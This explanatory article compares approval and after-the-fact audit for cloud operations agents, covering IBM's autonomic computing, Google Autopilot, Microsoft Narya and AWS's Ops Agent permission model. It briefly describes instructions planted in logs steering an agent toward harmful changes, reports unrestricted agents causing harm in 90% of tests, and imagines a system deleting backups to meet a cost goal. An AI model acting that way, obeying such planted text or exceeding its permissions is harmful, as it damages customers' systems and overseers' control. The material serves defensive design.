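# Autonomous cloud operations agents and the shift from approving actions to auditing outcomes

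## What cloud operators do and where their approval comes in

Cloud operations is the work of keeping software running on rented computers. A company that sells shoes online, for example, usually rents servers, storage and databases from a provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Its own staff decide how much to rent, how to set it up and what to do when something breaks. These staff are operators, whether their job title is system administrator, platform engineer, site reliability engineer or something else.

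An operations agent is software built on a language model, an AI that reads and writes text. It uses tools to inspect a cloud system and may propose or make changes to it. Cloud vendors and startups now sell these agents, and every buyer has to decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval. Requiring approval for each change delays the repair until someone responds. Checking only the results afterwards removes that delay, but a wrong change will already have run by the time anyone reviews it.

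### A slow web shop

In an invented example, a shop's developers release a new version of its checkout service, the program that takes orders, at 14:00 on a weekday. The new version opens a database connection for each order but, because of a bug, sometimes fails to close it. The database accepts at most 500 connections. By 14:10 few are free, orders are waiting for them, and a page that used to load in a third of a second takes eight seconds.

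Monitoring software detects this in the shop's telemetry (the metrics, logs and request traces that a running system emits) and alerts the operator on duty. In the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 handbook on site reliability engineering (keeping software services available and fast), an alert means that a human must act at once. A problem that can wait a few days becomes a ticket, and everything else goes into a log that people read only when they have a reason to.

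The operator then diagnoses the problem. The number of visitors is normal, so a rush of customers is not the cause. The traces show orders waiting for the database, and the trouble began minutes after the release. The root cause is the fault that explains the symptoms and whose repair ends the incident, in this case the unclosed connection. The operator does not know that yet and does not need to, because the timing is reason enough to suspect the release.

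The operator now picks a mitigation, a change that ends or reduces the harm. Adding servers would make the problem worse, because each new copy of the checkout service would also leak connections and the database would run out of them sooner. Going back to the previous version (a rollback) is better, as long as the new version has not changed the layout of the database. If it has, the old version might fail to read the orders placed since 14:00. The operator confirms that the layout is unchanged, rolls back at 14:20, and then checks both that pages load quickly and that orders go through.

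The next day, the developers fix the leak and add a test to keep it from returning, and the team writes a postmortem, an account of what happened and what to change. One likely change is to release in stages, with a new version first getting a small fraction of the traffic. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires this for every non-emergency rollout. Releasing in stages limits a bug's blast radius, which is how much of the system or how many of its users it can affect.

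The shop's problem is common. Hilton (2017), an engineer at Google, wrote that the company had seen so many outages from releases that it assumed every new release might contain a bug. Google's rule of thumb, based on its own services, was that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. Rolling back a change to fix an outage is itself a change to a live system, and it can also go wrong.

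### Four kinds of work

Repairing incidents is the most visible part of the job, but operators also do provisioning, which means setting up new servers, databases and networks, for instance when the shop opens a branch in another country. They often do this through infrastructure as code, in which files describe the desired servers and settings and a tool creates or changes them to match. Operators also scale services, adding capacity when demand rises, as before a holiday sale, and removing it when demand falls. They control costs by finding what the company pays for but does not need, such as a test database unused since spring or a server four times too large for its load.

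Some operations tasks are riskier than others. Google treated provisioning as riskier than shifting load between existing machines, which its teams often did several times an hour, because new capacity also brings changes to configuration files, load balancers and networks. Much scaling has long run without anyone's approval. Cost control includes some of the most dangerous actions, even though it looks harmless. Deleting an unused database saves money, for example, but can't be undone without a backup.

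### What an approval step is for

In a change-approval step, someone other than the person who wants a change reviews it before it runs. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, gives two main purposes for this step, which are to lower the risk of the change and to satisfy rules on segregation of duties. Under these rules, nobody may both write and approve a change, so no individual controls a process from end to end. Segregation of duties is a legal requirement for banks and insurers in the European Union. Aquilina (2026), in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, lists it and thorough record-keeping among the requirements of the act, which is distinct from the research programme with the same initials.

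Approval serves the second purpose almost by definition, but whether it serves the first is less clear. Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a committee that meets to review them. In its 2019 research, DORA found that approval by such outside bodies slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar result from its own survey, in which good change management in general correlated strongly with availability but sending every change to a board did not.

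Britain's Financial Conduct Authority studied more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that 98.4% of the changes caused no incident and that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. In some firms, the board had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Yet major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Changes caused 24% of the high-severity incidents, compared with 7.4% of all incidents that customers noticed.

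A board that approves nine in ten changes may be a rubber stamp, or it may deter people from submitting bad changes, and you can't tell which from the approval rate alone. The findings also don't apply directly to operations agents. A committee that meets every other week is very different from an operator reviewing one rollback during an outage, and DORA itself recommends review by a colleague close to the work, backed by automated tests. The worry about attention does apply to operators. Google wanted people out of routine rollouts partly because they tire and stop looking closely at what they have seen many times.

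### Four degrees of human control

Suppose the shop now has an operations agent. Its role, the named set of permissions that a person or program takes on in a cloud account, largely determines what it may do. The same afternoon can then have four different outcomes.

An agent limited to observation reads telemetry and reports what it finds. By 14:13 it has told the operator that checkout slowed soon after the 14:00 release and that orders are waiting for the database. The operator chooses a remedy and rolls back the release at 14:18. A wrong report can still mislead the operator, but the agent's role gives it no permission to change anything.

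Under proposal, the agent also recommends the rollback and writes out the command. The operator reads the command and runs it under their own role, so the operator is the one who acts. The agent still cannot change the shop directly, but it has more influence than before, because a hurried operator may paste in a command without working out what it does.

Under per-action approval, a human must approve each change before it runs. The agent prepares the rollback, then stops and asks the operator, who approves it at 14:16. The agent then carries out the rollback and checks the result. A second change, such as restarting the database, needs a second approval. If the operator is on a train without reception, the rollback has to wait and the shop stays slow.

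Under outcome audit, the agent rolls back at 14:14 without asking. The operator later reviews the agent's evidence, the change it made and the effect on the shop, and can reverse the change or narrow the agent's permissions. This is the fastest arrangement. "Humans add latency," as Google put it, and a system that can avoid emergencies that need human intervention will be available more of the time, even if it fails more often. But if the agent had misread the slowdown as a shortage of servers and added twenty, a person asked for approval might have caught the mistake. An operator who audits the change afterwards can only shorten the harm and prevent a repeat.

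How much that matters depends on the action. Twenty surplus servers cost some money, and service was worse for fifteen minutes. If the agent had deleted the orders database, an audit could not have restored it. A single company can therefore sensibly give an agent different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. It might audit the outcomes of rollbacks, require approval for each network change, and let the agent only observe anything that holds customers' data.

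### Standing approval

Standing approval sits between per-action approval and outcome audit. A human authorises a class of changes in advance, and the agent then makes changes in that class without asking. The shop's operators might let the agent return the checkout service to its previous version, at most once a day, if the current version is less than two hours old, an alert is active and the database layout is unchanged. At 14:14 all these conditions hold, so the agent rolls the service back. The operators approved this kind of rollback weeks earlier, on a quiet day, and did not review this particular one.

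The practice of preapproving routine changes is much older than language models. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, calls them standard changes. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026) defines a standard change as a common, low-risk, pre-authorised change with repeatable steps and a proven history of success. It needs no approval from a colleague or a board each time. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university policy on the same model, distinguishes standard changes from normal changes, which need assessment and authorisation, and from emergency changes, which must happen as soon as possible. Guidance for federal computer systems from the US standards agency, NIST (2011), gives suppliers' security patches and the replacement of faulty hardware as examples of changes an organisation may preapprove. Staff must still test and document such changes beforehand. The guidance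 also asks for rules on how to analyse, test and approve a change after someone has made it outside the normal process, which is close to an outcome audit.

An operations agent only partly fits this tradition. A standard change is pre-approved because people have carried out the same steps many times, but an agent may work out new steps for each incident. Operators can still approve a class of changes by its effect, specifying the action, the service and the conditions, and enforce those limits through the agent's role. But they have no fixed script with a track record to rely on, so until the agent has its own track record, they have to use audits to decide whether to keep or withdraw the approval.

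### Self-management before language models

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, argued that computer systems were growing too complex for people to manage and should run themselves. IBM called this autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), Ganek and Corbi attributed about 40% of outages to operator error. They blamed these errors on the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds, not on the operators' training.

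*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes what IBM meant by self-managing systems. Administrators set high-level goals, and the system works out how to meet them. Self-management consists of four abilities. Self-configuration means that new components fit themselves into the system, and self-optimisation means that the system keeps tuning its own performance and cost. A self-healing system finds, diagnoses and repairs its faults, and a self-protecting one defends itself against attacks and cascading failures. The first three abilities cover the four kinds of operations work, because self-optimisation includes both scaling and cost control.

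The mechanism was a control loop in which a program called an autonomic manager monitors a component, analyses the readings, plans a response, executes it and then monitors again. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. Kephart and Chess illustrate the loop with an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component uses the log files to identify the module that caused the fault and sends a report to a developer. The events are almost the same as in the web shop example, and nobody approves the rollback. By IBM's standard, an agent that explains an outage and waits has done the monitoring and analysis, and one that also recommends a repair has done the planning, but self-healing also requires executing the repair.

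IBM expected people to hand over control gradually, as their trust grew. Ganek and Corbi described five levels, which roughly correspond to the four degrees of control.

| IBM's level | What the system does | What the staff do | Nearest degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Emits data from many separate sources | Manage each element by hand | None |
| Managed | Gathers the data in fewer places | Analyse and act | Observation only, without the diagnosis |
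| Predictive | Monitors, correlates, recommends | Approve and initiate actions | Proposal or per-action approval |
| Adaptive | Monitors, correlates, acts | Manage performance against agreed service targets | Standing approval or outcome audit |
| Autonomic | Runs under business rules and policies | Concentrate on what the business needs | Beyond all four: people set goals only |

The predictive level does not distinguish between approved changes that the human carries out and those that the software carries out, a difference that matters a good deal for agents. Outcome audit already appears in an example where a web server is about to freeze. The software compares live data with past problems and resets the size of a memory cache, and the administrator receives a report of the action taken.

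Kephart and Chess also warned that, although people would make fewer mistakes running systems, any mistake in stating a goal would have far larger consequences and be very hard to trace. For example, a system given the goal of cutting the monthly bill by a fifth could meet it by deleting backups.

The next wave, AIOps, was more modest. The research firm Gartner coined the term in 2016, when, according to ITPro Today's *IT Culture Has Not Caught up to Artificial Intelligence Operations--Yet*, it stood for algorithmic operations. It now means using machine learning on operational data to detect, group and diagnose faults. Gartner (2017) traced AIOps to earlier analytics tools and saw its main use as processing event streams from monitoring tools, with a "possible" link to tools that would carry out its advice. Gartner's analyst said the main obstacle to adoption was the difficulty of telling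 marketing jargon from actual capability.

That link mostly stayed weak. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers from 2020 to 2024 and describes the limits of older methods. Engineers had to prepare the data extensively, and the models handled free text such as logs poorly. A model trained on one system did much worse on another, or on the same system after small changes. Attempts at automatic repair mostly stopped at sorting incidents or recommending a solution.

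Research on language models for this work surged after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. According to Zhang and colleagues, these models can read logs and incident reports directly, transfer from one system to another, and identify both the cause of a fault and the component involved in one answer. The models can also write scripts and call outside tools, so they can act as agents as well as help with diagnosis. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?* (2024) reused IBM's title and returned to IBM's question. It tested a group of language-model agents on managing Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop built from many small services, and graded them on a five-level scale of autonomous maintenance. Neither Horn's colleagues nor Kephart and Chess had thought the goal would need anything like this. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who led the launch of IBM's project, said in 2001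 that he did not mean "any far out AI project".

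## Google Autopilot and Microsoft Narya: automation without approval before language models

By 2020, Google and Microsoft each let software make some operations decisions without human approval. Google's Autopilot set how much memory and processor time each program on the company's internal cloud could use. Microsoft's Narya moved customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical servers) off servers that seemed about to fail. Neither system used a language model. The published accounts are detailed enough to show why nobody had to approve each action, and to check whether the same reasons apply to an operations agent.

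### How Autopilot set limits

A job on Google's internal cloud, such as a file service, runs as many identical copies called tasks. Before Autopilot, the job's owner had to set limits on each task's memory and processor (CPU) time. A task above its CPU limit slows down when the machine is busy, and the system may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit. Owners therefore asked for more than they needed. Google charged them for what they reserved, but *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen et al., 2020) reports that this had little effect because a crash hurts an owner far more than idle memory does. Limits also go out of date when traffic grows or a new version needs more memory, but owners seldom revised them. In a sample of 10,000 jobs with manual limits, owners made 334 changes in a month.

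Autopilot calculated the limits from past use and could change them while a job was running. The simpler of its two methods gives recent measurements more weight:

weight = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the time in which a measurement loses half its weight, 12 hours for CPU and 48 hours for memory. Suppose a task uses 4 processor cores now and used 2 12 hours ago. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so the weighted average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3 cores, compared with a plain average of 3. Autopilot used such averages to set CPU limits for background jobs, which can run slowly without much harm. It used a high percentile for jobs that answer users' requests. It usually based memory limits on peak use or something close to it, since running out of memory is worse than running slowly. It then added a safety margin, typically 10–15%, and applied the highest recommendation of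 the past hour, so that limits rose quickly and fell slowly.

The second method learns from each job's history how fast to forget old measurements and how large a margin to add. It starts by giving every possible limit L a cost. In simplified notation:

cost(L) = a × O(L) + b × U(L) + c × D(L)

O(L) counts the recent measurements above L, which are overruns. U(L) counts those below L and stands for waste. D(L) is 1 if L differs from the limit chosen last time and 0 if it is the same, because a change of limit may force a task to move to another machine. The weights a, b and c set how much each of these matters, and Google's engineers tuned them in simulations on past data. Every five minutes, new measurements update the counts:

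new O(L) = (1 − d) × old O(L) + d × (latest measurements above L)

Here d is between 0 and 1, and a larger d reduces the weight of old measurements faster. U(L) is calculated the same way from the measurements below L. The method picks the limit with the lowest cost and adds the safety margin.

In an invented example, a job has ten tasks and steady memory use, so the old and new counts are the same. Six tasks peak at exactly 2 GB, three at 3 GB and one at 4 GB. The last choice was 5 GB, and the weights are a = 10, b = 1 and c = 0.5.

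| Limit L | Overruns O | Underruns U | Change D | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 4 | 0 | 1 | 40 + 0 + 0.5 = 40.5 |
| 3 GB | 1 | 6 | 1 | 10 + 6 + 0.5 = 16.5 |
| 4 GB | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 + 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 |
| 5 GB | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 |

The method picks 4 GB. If c were 2, the benefit would not justify the change and the limit would stay at 5 GB. If a were 1, the method would pick 2 GB, which four of the ten tasks would exceed.

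Autopilot ran many versions of this calculation side by side, each with its own d and safety margin. For each job, it used the version that would have performed best on that job's history, with a small penalty for switching. It could compare versions without trying their limits on live jobs, because a task's measured memory use was enough to calculate how well any other limit would have performed.

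### What Autopilot achieved, and how engineers came to accept it

Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 jobs for each method of setting limits over a month. Under a hard memory limit, the system kills a task as soon as it exceeds the limit. Under a soft limit, the system kills the task only when the whole machine runs short of memory. They classified a day as seriously bad for a job if memory exhaustion killed about a seventh of its tasks, and at least four.

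| How the job got its limits | Average share of memory unused | Seriously bad days, all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Manually, hard limit | 60% | 862 |
| Manually, soft limit | 46% | 1,059 |
| Autopilot, decaying weights | 31% | 142 |
| Autopilot, learned | 23% | 109 |

The learned method left half as much memory idle as manual soft limits did, and had about an eighth to a tenth as many bad days as either kind of manual limit. The comparison was not randomised, though, and some owners may have kept manual limits because their jobs were hard to predict. The 500 jobs that switched provide a better test. Their share of unused memory fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, and the number of days on which a job ran out of memory at all fell from 348 to 48.

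Google needed more than these gains to persuade engineers, so it introduced each new method in stages. It first tried the method in simulation, then ran it next to the live system, logging its recommendations without applying them. Engineers paid particular attention to the jobs on which it did worst. Next they applied it to a small share of users in one cluster, a group of roughly 10,000 machines, where other clusters could take over the traffic if everything failed. They then released it more widely, one cluster at a time, hours apart.

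Job owners could see on their usual dashboard what Autopilot would have done, even if they had not adopted it. One such dashboard shows a new release leaking memory. Alerts began at about 17:30, and the engineer on duty did not manage to raise the memory limit until 19:30. Autopilot would have raised it without waiting, leaving more time to find the leak. Owners could also set upper and lower bounds or supply their own formula.

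Google eventually made Autopilot the default for new jobs and small existing ones, with advance notice and a way to opt out, and met almost no resistance. Large production jobs still needed explicit consent from their owners, who gave it once for all later changes to a job's limits. By the time of publication, Autopilot managed over 48% of the resources Google used. It also directly inspired the equivalent tool in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running such jobs. Customers using Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling* can choose between recommendations and automatic changes.

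### How Narya predicted failures and chose a response

Microsoft had a harder problem, because once it moved a virtual machine off a server, it could not observe what would have happened otherwise. Before Narya, Azure treated every predicted server failure the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the server, moved the existing ones it could, waited seven days, moved the rest by force and sent the server for repair. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports that this was too slow for a badly damaged disk and needlessly disruptive when the prediction was wrong.

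Narya predicted server failures using 51 rules written by experts and a machine-learning model. One rule flagged any server whose processor reported two internal errors within 30 days. The model used more than 100 streams of measurements to estimate each server's chance of failing within seven days, and flagged the server if that chance was above one half. About 79% of the flagged servers failed or turned out to have the suspected fault, and Narya caught about 51% of the failures it was meant to predict. Because about one in five alarms was false, any response had to be tolerable on a healthy server.

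The possible responses came from a short list that engineers had written in advance. They combined a few basic actions:

- discouraging or blocking new virtual machines on the server
- live migration, which copies a running virtual machine to another server with only a brief pause
- a forced move, which interrupts the virtual machine
- restarting the server's operating system while keeping the virtual machines in memory
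- shutting the server down for diagnosis

Narya could also do nothing. It could not invent combinations of its own, because Levy and colleagues thought free exploration might harm customers.

Narya ran controlled experiments to find the best response to a given type of warning. It assigned each flagged server a response effectively at random, counted the interruptions that followed, and adopted the response that led to significantly fewer. A server flagged twice received the same response both times, so the effects of different responses did not mix. Half of the experiments took more than about 30 days to reach a result, and the longest took 140.

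While such an experiment runs, many servers keep getting the worse response. Narya therefore also used a bandit algorithm, which learns how well each response works while choosing between them. The algorithm, Thompson sampling, picks each response with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the results so far. If moving the virtual machines has an 80% chance of being best and doing nothing has a 20% chance, Narya moves the machines on about four in five newly flagged servers. Recent results count more than old ones, so the choice can change when the system does. For one warning about slow disk access, doing nothing looked better until late March 2020, when moving the machines became better. The algorithm switched, though the engineers never found out what had changed.

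In March 2020, Narya caused 26% fewer interruptions than the old fixed response would have. Making the perfect choice every time would have reduced them by 35%. Both figures cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targeted.

*Advancing failure prediction and mitigation* gives a timed example. At 20:15 Narya predicted that a server's disk would fail, and at 20:32 it blocked new virtual machines from the server and began moving the existing ones. Nine moved successfully over the next few hours. The server failed the following evening, and the 15 virtual machines still on it had to restart. Technicians later confirmed the fault and replaced the disk. A human approver could hardly have done better, and experts were often wrong about which action would work. For instance, after promising offline tests, engineers added the memory-preserving restart as a response to disk-controller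 errors, but it failed on all 51 servers where Narya tried it.

Outdated prediction rules sometimes flagged many healthy servers at once, so engineers added a separate detector that let them pause a faulty rule. Some harm to customers did not show up in the count of interruptions, so the team began monitoring support tickets. Levy and colleagues still had engineers analyse the experiments because they knew their measure of harm was incomplete. These engineers audited the outcomes of the whole policy rather than those of each action.

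Microsoft has since replaced Narya with a broader system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which has run since 2024. *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* (Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues) reports that it cut reboots by a further 36% or more. If the system cannot move a virtual machine, it prompts the customer to do so before a deadline. Another Microsoft system, described in *Deoxys* (2024), chooses only between rebooting a failing server and redeploying its virtual machines elsewhere. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained it on past records because they judged live experiments too risky. It reduced downtime by 53%. When its confidence is low, it returns to the old rules.

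### Why nobody had to approve each action

The number of decisions alone ruled out human approval. Google estimated that changing limits manually took half an hour each time, so the 334 changes in its sample took about one person-month. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times as often, and making that many changes by hand for 10,000 jobs would have taken a few hundred full-time people. Placing virtual machines on servers requires even more frequent decisions. Ling, Worah and colleagues report in *LAVA* (2025) that Google's scheduler handles 10 to 100 requests a second. Even at the lower rate, with each approval taking five seconds, fifty people would have to approve requests without a break.

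Both systems also had feedback that could be linked to each decision and expressed as a number. Autopilot's feedback arrived within minutes and Narya's took 10 to 30 days, so fast feedback was helpful but not essential. Because Narya's feedback was slow, Microsoft needed many similar cases and a comparison group to learn from it.

The actions were mostly reversible: Autopilot could raise a limit again, and Narya could reopen a server to new virtual machines. But no one can undo a crash or an interruption. Google could accept crashes because its jobs run many copies and can lose a few, and it was more cautious with jobs that tolerate crashes badly. Keeping the damage from a single mistake small mattered more than being able to reverse the action.

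Fixed limits kept many small mistakes from adding up to a large one. Narya could take only a limited number of servers in a cluster out of use at once for the same reason, and engineers banned certain actions for certain faults. These limits were separate from the learning algorithm, which could not relax them. In simulations without such safeguards, the bandit algorithm settled on a single response to disk-controller errors in 27% of runs, and in about a fifth of those runs that response was the worst one.

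Automation without approval was practical because these systems had few possible actions. Autopilot mainly adjusted a few numbers per job, and Narya chose from a handful of tested responses, so engineers could work out the possible consequences in advance. Such limits do not guarantee safety, however. The AWS outage of October 2025 began in conventional automation that did little more than update DNS records, which map names to internet addresses.

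### Agents that can run almost any command

An operations agent with command-line access meets few of these conditions by default. It can restart a service, but it can also delete a database, open a network to the public or change access permissions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that AI agents can call by how well a user could recover from their effects. They labelled 333 as read-only. Of the other 203, 115 fell into the least recoverable class, which includes sending information to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched the reviewed labels. Most of the mismatches were changes to a more cautious label, so the share of risky tools may be higher than the draft suggests.

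Even a command that looks harmless can be hard to classify. A database query that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Undoing a change can also cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, removing a table that an agent had created returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row that someone else had added later.

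The blast radius is also less predictable. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) examined records from Alibaba, whose applications consist of many small services that call one another. Restarting one service affected eight services in the median case and 177 in the worst. The connections change with traffic and new releases, so operators can't rely on a fixed list of safe restarts.

Feedback is also scarcer. Narya could compare responses across many servers with the same warning, but a company with five serious incidents a month, each with a different cause, has little to compare. It can quickly see whether a service has recovered, but not whether another repair would have worked better or whether this one has weakened something elsewhere. But with only five incidents a month, a person can approve every repair. The main reason to let an agent act alone during an outage is therefore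 to avoid the delay of waiting for approval. The sheer number of decisions, which was the decisive reason for Google, hardly applies here.

Developers can restore some of the old conditions by restricting the agent. In Bindschaedler's design, a language-model agent can request only seven actions, including restarting a service, diverting traffic from it, changing its capacity and restoring an earlier configuration. Each has a defined target and a defined way to retry, reverse or compensate for it. A small conventional program checks every request before it runs, rejects those outside the affected group of services and returns the reason to the agent. The seven actions exclude irreversible ones, which an operator must authorise separately.

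In live tests on demonstration applications, agents with unrestricted commands caused harm in 90% of cases, and restricted agents in none. The agents ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the 90% probably overstates the danger from current models. The result for restricted agents should depend less on the model, because forbidden commands never run, whichever model proposes them. But the design assumes that the agent's errors are unintentional and that nobody has tampered with the telemetry. It is also somewhat slower, and for services that already restart themselves quickly, the agent's processing time can outweigh any benefit.

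Other designs allow a wider range of actions and rely on separating the agent's roles or undoing its repairs. *AOI* (2026) splits a diagnosis agent into one part that observes, one that probes without changing anything and one that executes commands from a strict list. STRATUS, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, saves the system's state before each repair and reverses the repair if a measure of severity gets worse. This resembles Narya's feedback loop within a single incident, but it helps only if the measure captures the harm and the saved state is enough to reverse it.

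*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for network and cloud operations, proposes sorting an agent's permitted actions by risk before it acts. Low-risk actions can be undone by a well-tested method. High-risk ones include changing the layout of a database, rewriting broad access policies and permanently editing configuration. Neither Autopilot nor Narya could make such changes, so their record is not evidence that an agent could safely make them without approval.

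## AWS Ops Agent: from read-only investigation to approved changes

For almost nine months, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered an operations agent that could investigate a customer's systems but not change them. Since August 2026, the agent has also been able to make repairs, but only with actions from a fixed list, as in Bindschaedler's design. AWS requires a person to approve every change, which Bindschaedler did not require for routine actions. AWS renamed the product from AWS DevOps Agent to AWS Ops Agent in early December 2026.

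### From preview to write access

AWS (2025) announced the preview on 2 December 2025, describing an agent that triages incidents by itself and guides teams towards a repair. In its security advice from that period, AWS told customers to give the agent read-only permissions and avoid any that would let it modify or delete resources. AWS (2026) made the agent generally available on 31 March 2026 and extended its investigations to Microsoft's Azure cloud and customers' own data centres, but the agent still could not make repairs. *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, reports that the agent's permissions were read-only even for the newly added services, which cover billing data and network links.

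AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions for making changes, dates from 23 June. Write access followed on 25 August as "directed actions", which AWS's *What's new* defines as operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. They are off by default. In November AWS expanded them for outside services such as the code host GitHub and the alerting service PagerDuty, according to its *Document history*. On 2 December 2026, exactly a year after the preview, AWS documented mitigation plans that an operator can run one stage at a time.

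### How an investigation works

An investigation can start from a ticket, a monitoring tool's message, or an operator's request, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*. Schmidt's *AWS DevOps Agent*, a hands-on test for the training site AWS Fundamentals, found in April 2026 that alarms from CloudWatch, AWS's own monitoring service, could not start the agent directly. Schmidt had to write a small program to pass them on.

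Before anything breaks, the agent maps the customer's resources and their dependencies. The map helps it work out which services a fault could affect and which recent changes could have caused the fault. In Schmidt's account, the agent found 1,239 relationships before the first investigation. It can look only inside its Agent Space, a container in which administrators define the accounts, tools and people it works with.

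*From AI agent prototype to product*, a post by a member of the AWS team that Briefly republished, describes a lead agent that acts as "incident commander", the usual title for the person who directs the response to an outage. Specialised agents handle triage, root-cause analysis and mitigation. During triage, the system groups alarms that seem to come from the same event, so that one database failure does not set off twenty investigations. Customers can also tell it to skip some alarms, such as those that go off during planned maintenance.

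To find a root cause, the agent generates several competing hypotheses at once and looks for evidence for and against each, according to a summary of the same post, AWS News' *How AWS DevOps Agent uses multi-agent reasoning to find root causes* (2026). This is meant to avoid what AWS describes as confirmation bias, where an engineer forms a theory, finds one piece of supporting evidence and stops looking. For the slow web shop, the hypotheses might be a rush of customers, a failing database server and a fault in the 14:00 release. A normal number of visitors would count against the first, and a database that answers quickly once an order gets a connection would count against the second. That leaves the release, so the agent can then search its code changes for something that would use up connections.

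The agent finishes by writing a mitigation plan. According to AWS's current guide, the plan contains specific actions, a way to check whether they worked and a way to reverse them. It can also include instructions for a coding agent, because the permanent fix often belongs in the application's code. If the findings are not enough, the operator can open a case with AWS support, which receives the evidence gathered so far.

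Since late August, operators have been able to send a message to a running investigation, for example to mention a change that the agent can't see, and since October, to branch off from any step to try another line of inquiry. Since 26 November, a second agent, called the "Fast agent", has worked alongside the main investigation and shown a preliminary root cause. This lets the operator act sooner, but it could also bring back the problem that the competing hypotheses were meant to solve, since a person who has read one explanation may look less hard at the next.

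AWS also logs each reasoning step and action in a journal that the agent cannot alter, so an operator who doubts a diagnosis can check which evidence the agent used.

### Five conditions for a change

Two settings must be in place before the agent can change anything in an AWS account. An administrator gives the agent a separate role for actions in that account and then switches the feature on. After that, a change runs only if all of the following hold:

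1. The role allows the operation.
2. AWS includes the operation on its list of supported actions.
3. The agent's built-in rules do not forbid it.
4. An operator approves it at the time.
5. A temporary session policy, which AWS creates for the approved operation, allows it.

AWS's ready-made policy for the role allows every operation on every resource, except in nine groups that mostly concern identity, credentials and account management. Within those nine, it allows only eight harmless operations, such as listing roles. The policy therefore permits deleting every database in the account. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a test for Classmethod, called this rather broad compared with AWS's earlier care over read permissions.

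AWS describes the role as a ceiling that the agent never reaches, and the session policy is what keeps the agent below it. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second set of permissions attached, covering only the approved operation and the resources it affects. AWS's access system then allows an operation only if both sets do:

what the agent can do = what the role allows ∩ what the session policy allows

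The symbol ∩ means that both the role and the session policy must allow an operation. Suppose the role allows almost everything and the operator approves adding one route to one routing table. The session policy then contains only that operation on that table. If the agent used the same credentials to restart a database, AWS would refuse, even though the role allows restarts. If the customer's role instead doesn't allow new routes, the change fails even after the operator approves it.

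The agent builds the session policy only from the list of supported actions that AWS maintains. A customer can use the role to narrow the agent's permissions but cannot extend them beyond that list.

This design is particularly useful if someone manipulates the agent. An operations agent reads logs, tickets and code, and outsiders can influence some of that text, for example by sending a web request whose contents end up in an error log. A planted instruction might lead the agent to propose a harmful change, but it could not make the agent run a different change from the one on the operator's screen, provided the session policy matches what the operator saw. If the operator approves a harmful change, the session policy will allow it, leaving only the role, the list and the built-in rules as protection.

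### A repaired route and a blocked firewall rule

Takayama tried the new feature on 28 August 2026, three days after its release, by deliberately introducing faults into an AWS demonstration application.

For the first fault, Takayama deleted a rule from the database's security group, so the application could no longer reach the database. A security group is a set of firewall rules that determine which connections a resource accepts. The agent investigated and wrote a plan that included restoring access with the `authorize_security_group_ingress` operation. When Takayama asked it to carry out the plan, the system blocked the operation as unsupported. The role allowed the operation, but the list the agent uses to build session policies did not include it.

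The second fault was a connection error. The network lacked a route to its NAT gateway, which lets servers on a private network reach the internet. The agent again wrote a plan, this time using CreateRoute, an operation that AWS does support. It requested approval, Takayama pressed Approve, and the agent added the route. Takayama confirmed in the AWS console that the route existed and that the application was working again.

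Each repair adds one entry to a network configuration, and an operator can remove it later. AWS does not explain why it supports one and not the other, but a plausible reason is that a mistake in a security-group rule can do more harm. A bad rule can open a database to the whole internet, and anyone who copies data before the rule is removed will still have it afterward. A wrong route can also cause harm, but more often it just breaks a connection.

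The agent could diagnose a fault and recommend a repair that it could not perform, and Takayama discovered this only after asking for the repair. Operators would not want to discover this during an outage. The AWS console shows which operations the session policy covers, so a team can check its most common repairs beforehand. The test covered only two simple faults, both known to the tester. It confirms that the permission system works as AWS describes, but provides little evidence of how often the agent would choose the right repair.

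### What the agent refuses even with approval

Some operations stay forbidden no matter what the role allows or the operator says. Takayama quotes AWS's guide, which lists three groups of these operations and gives a reason for each.

The agent does not delete resources such as servers, storage buckets, database tables, functions or stacks (groups of resources that AWS creates and manages together). AWS wants operators to delete these themselves, with their own credentials, which takes more deliberate effort than pressing a button to approve a proposal.

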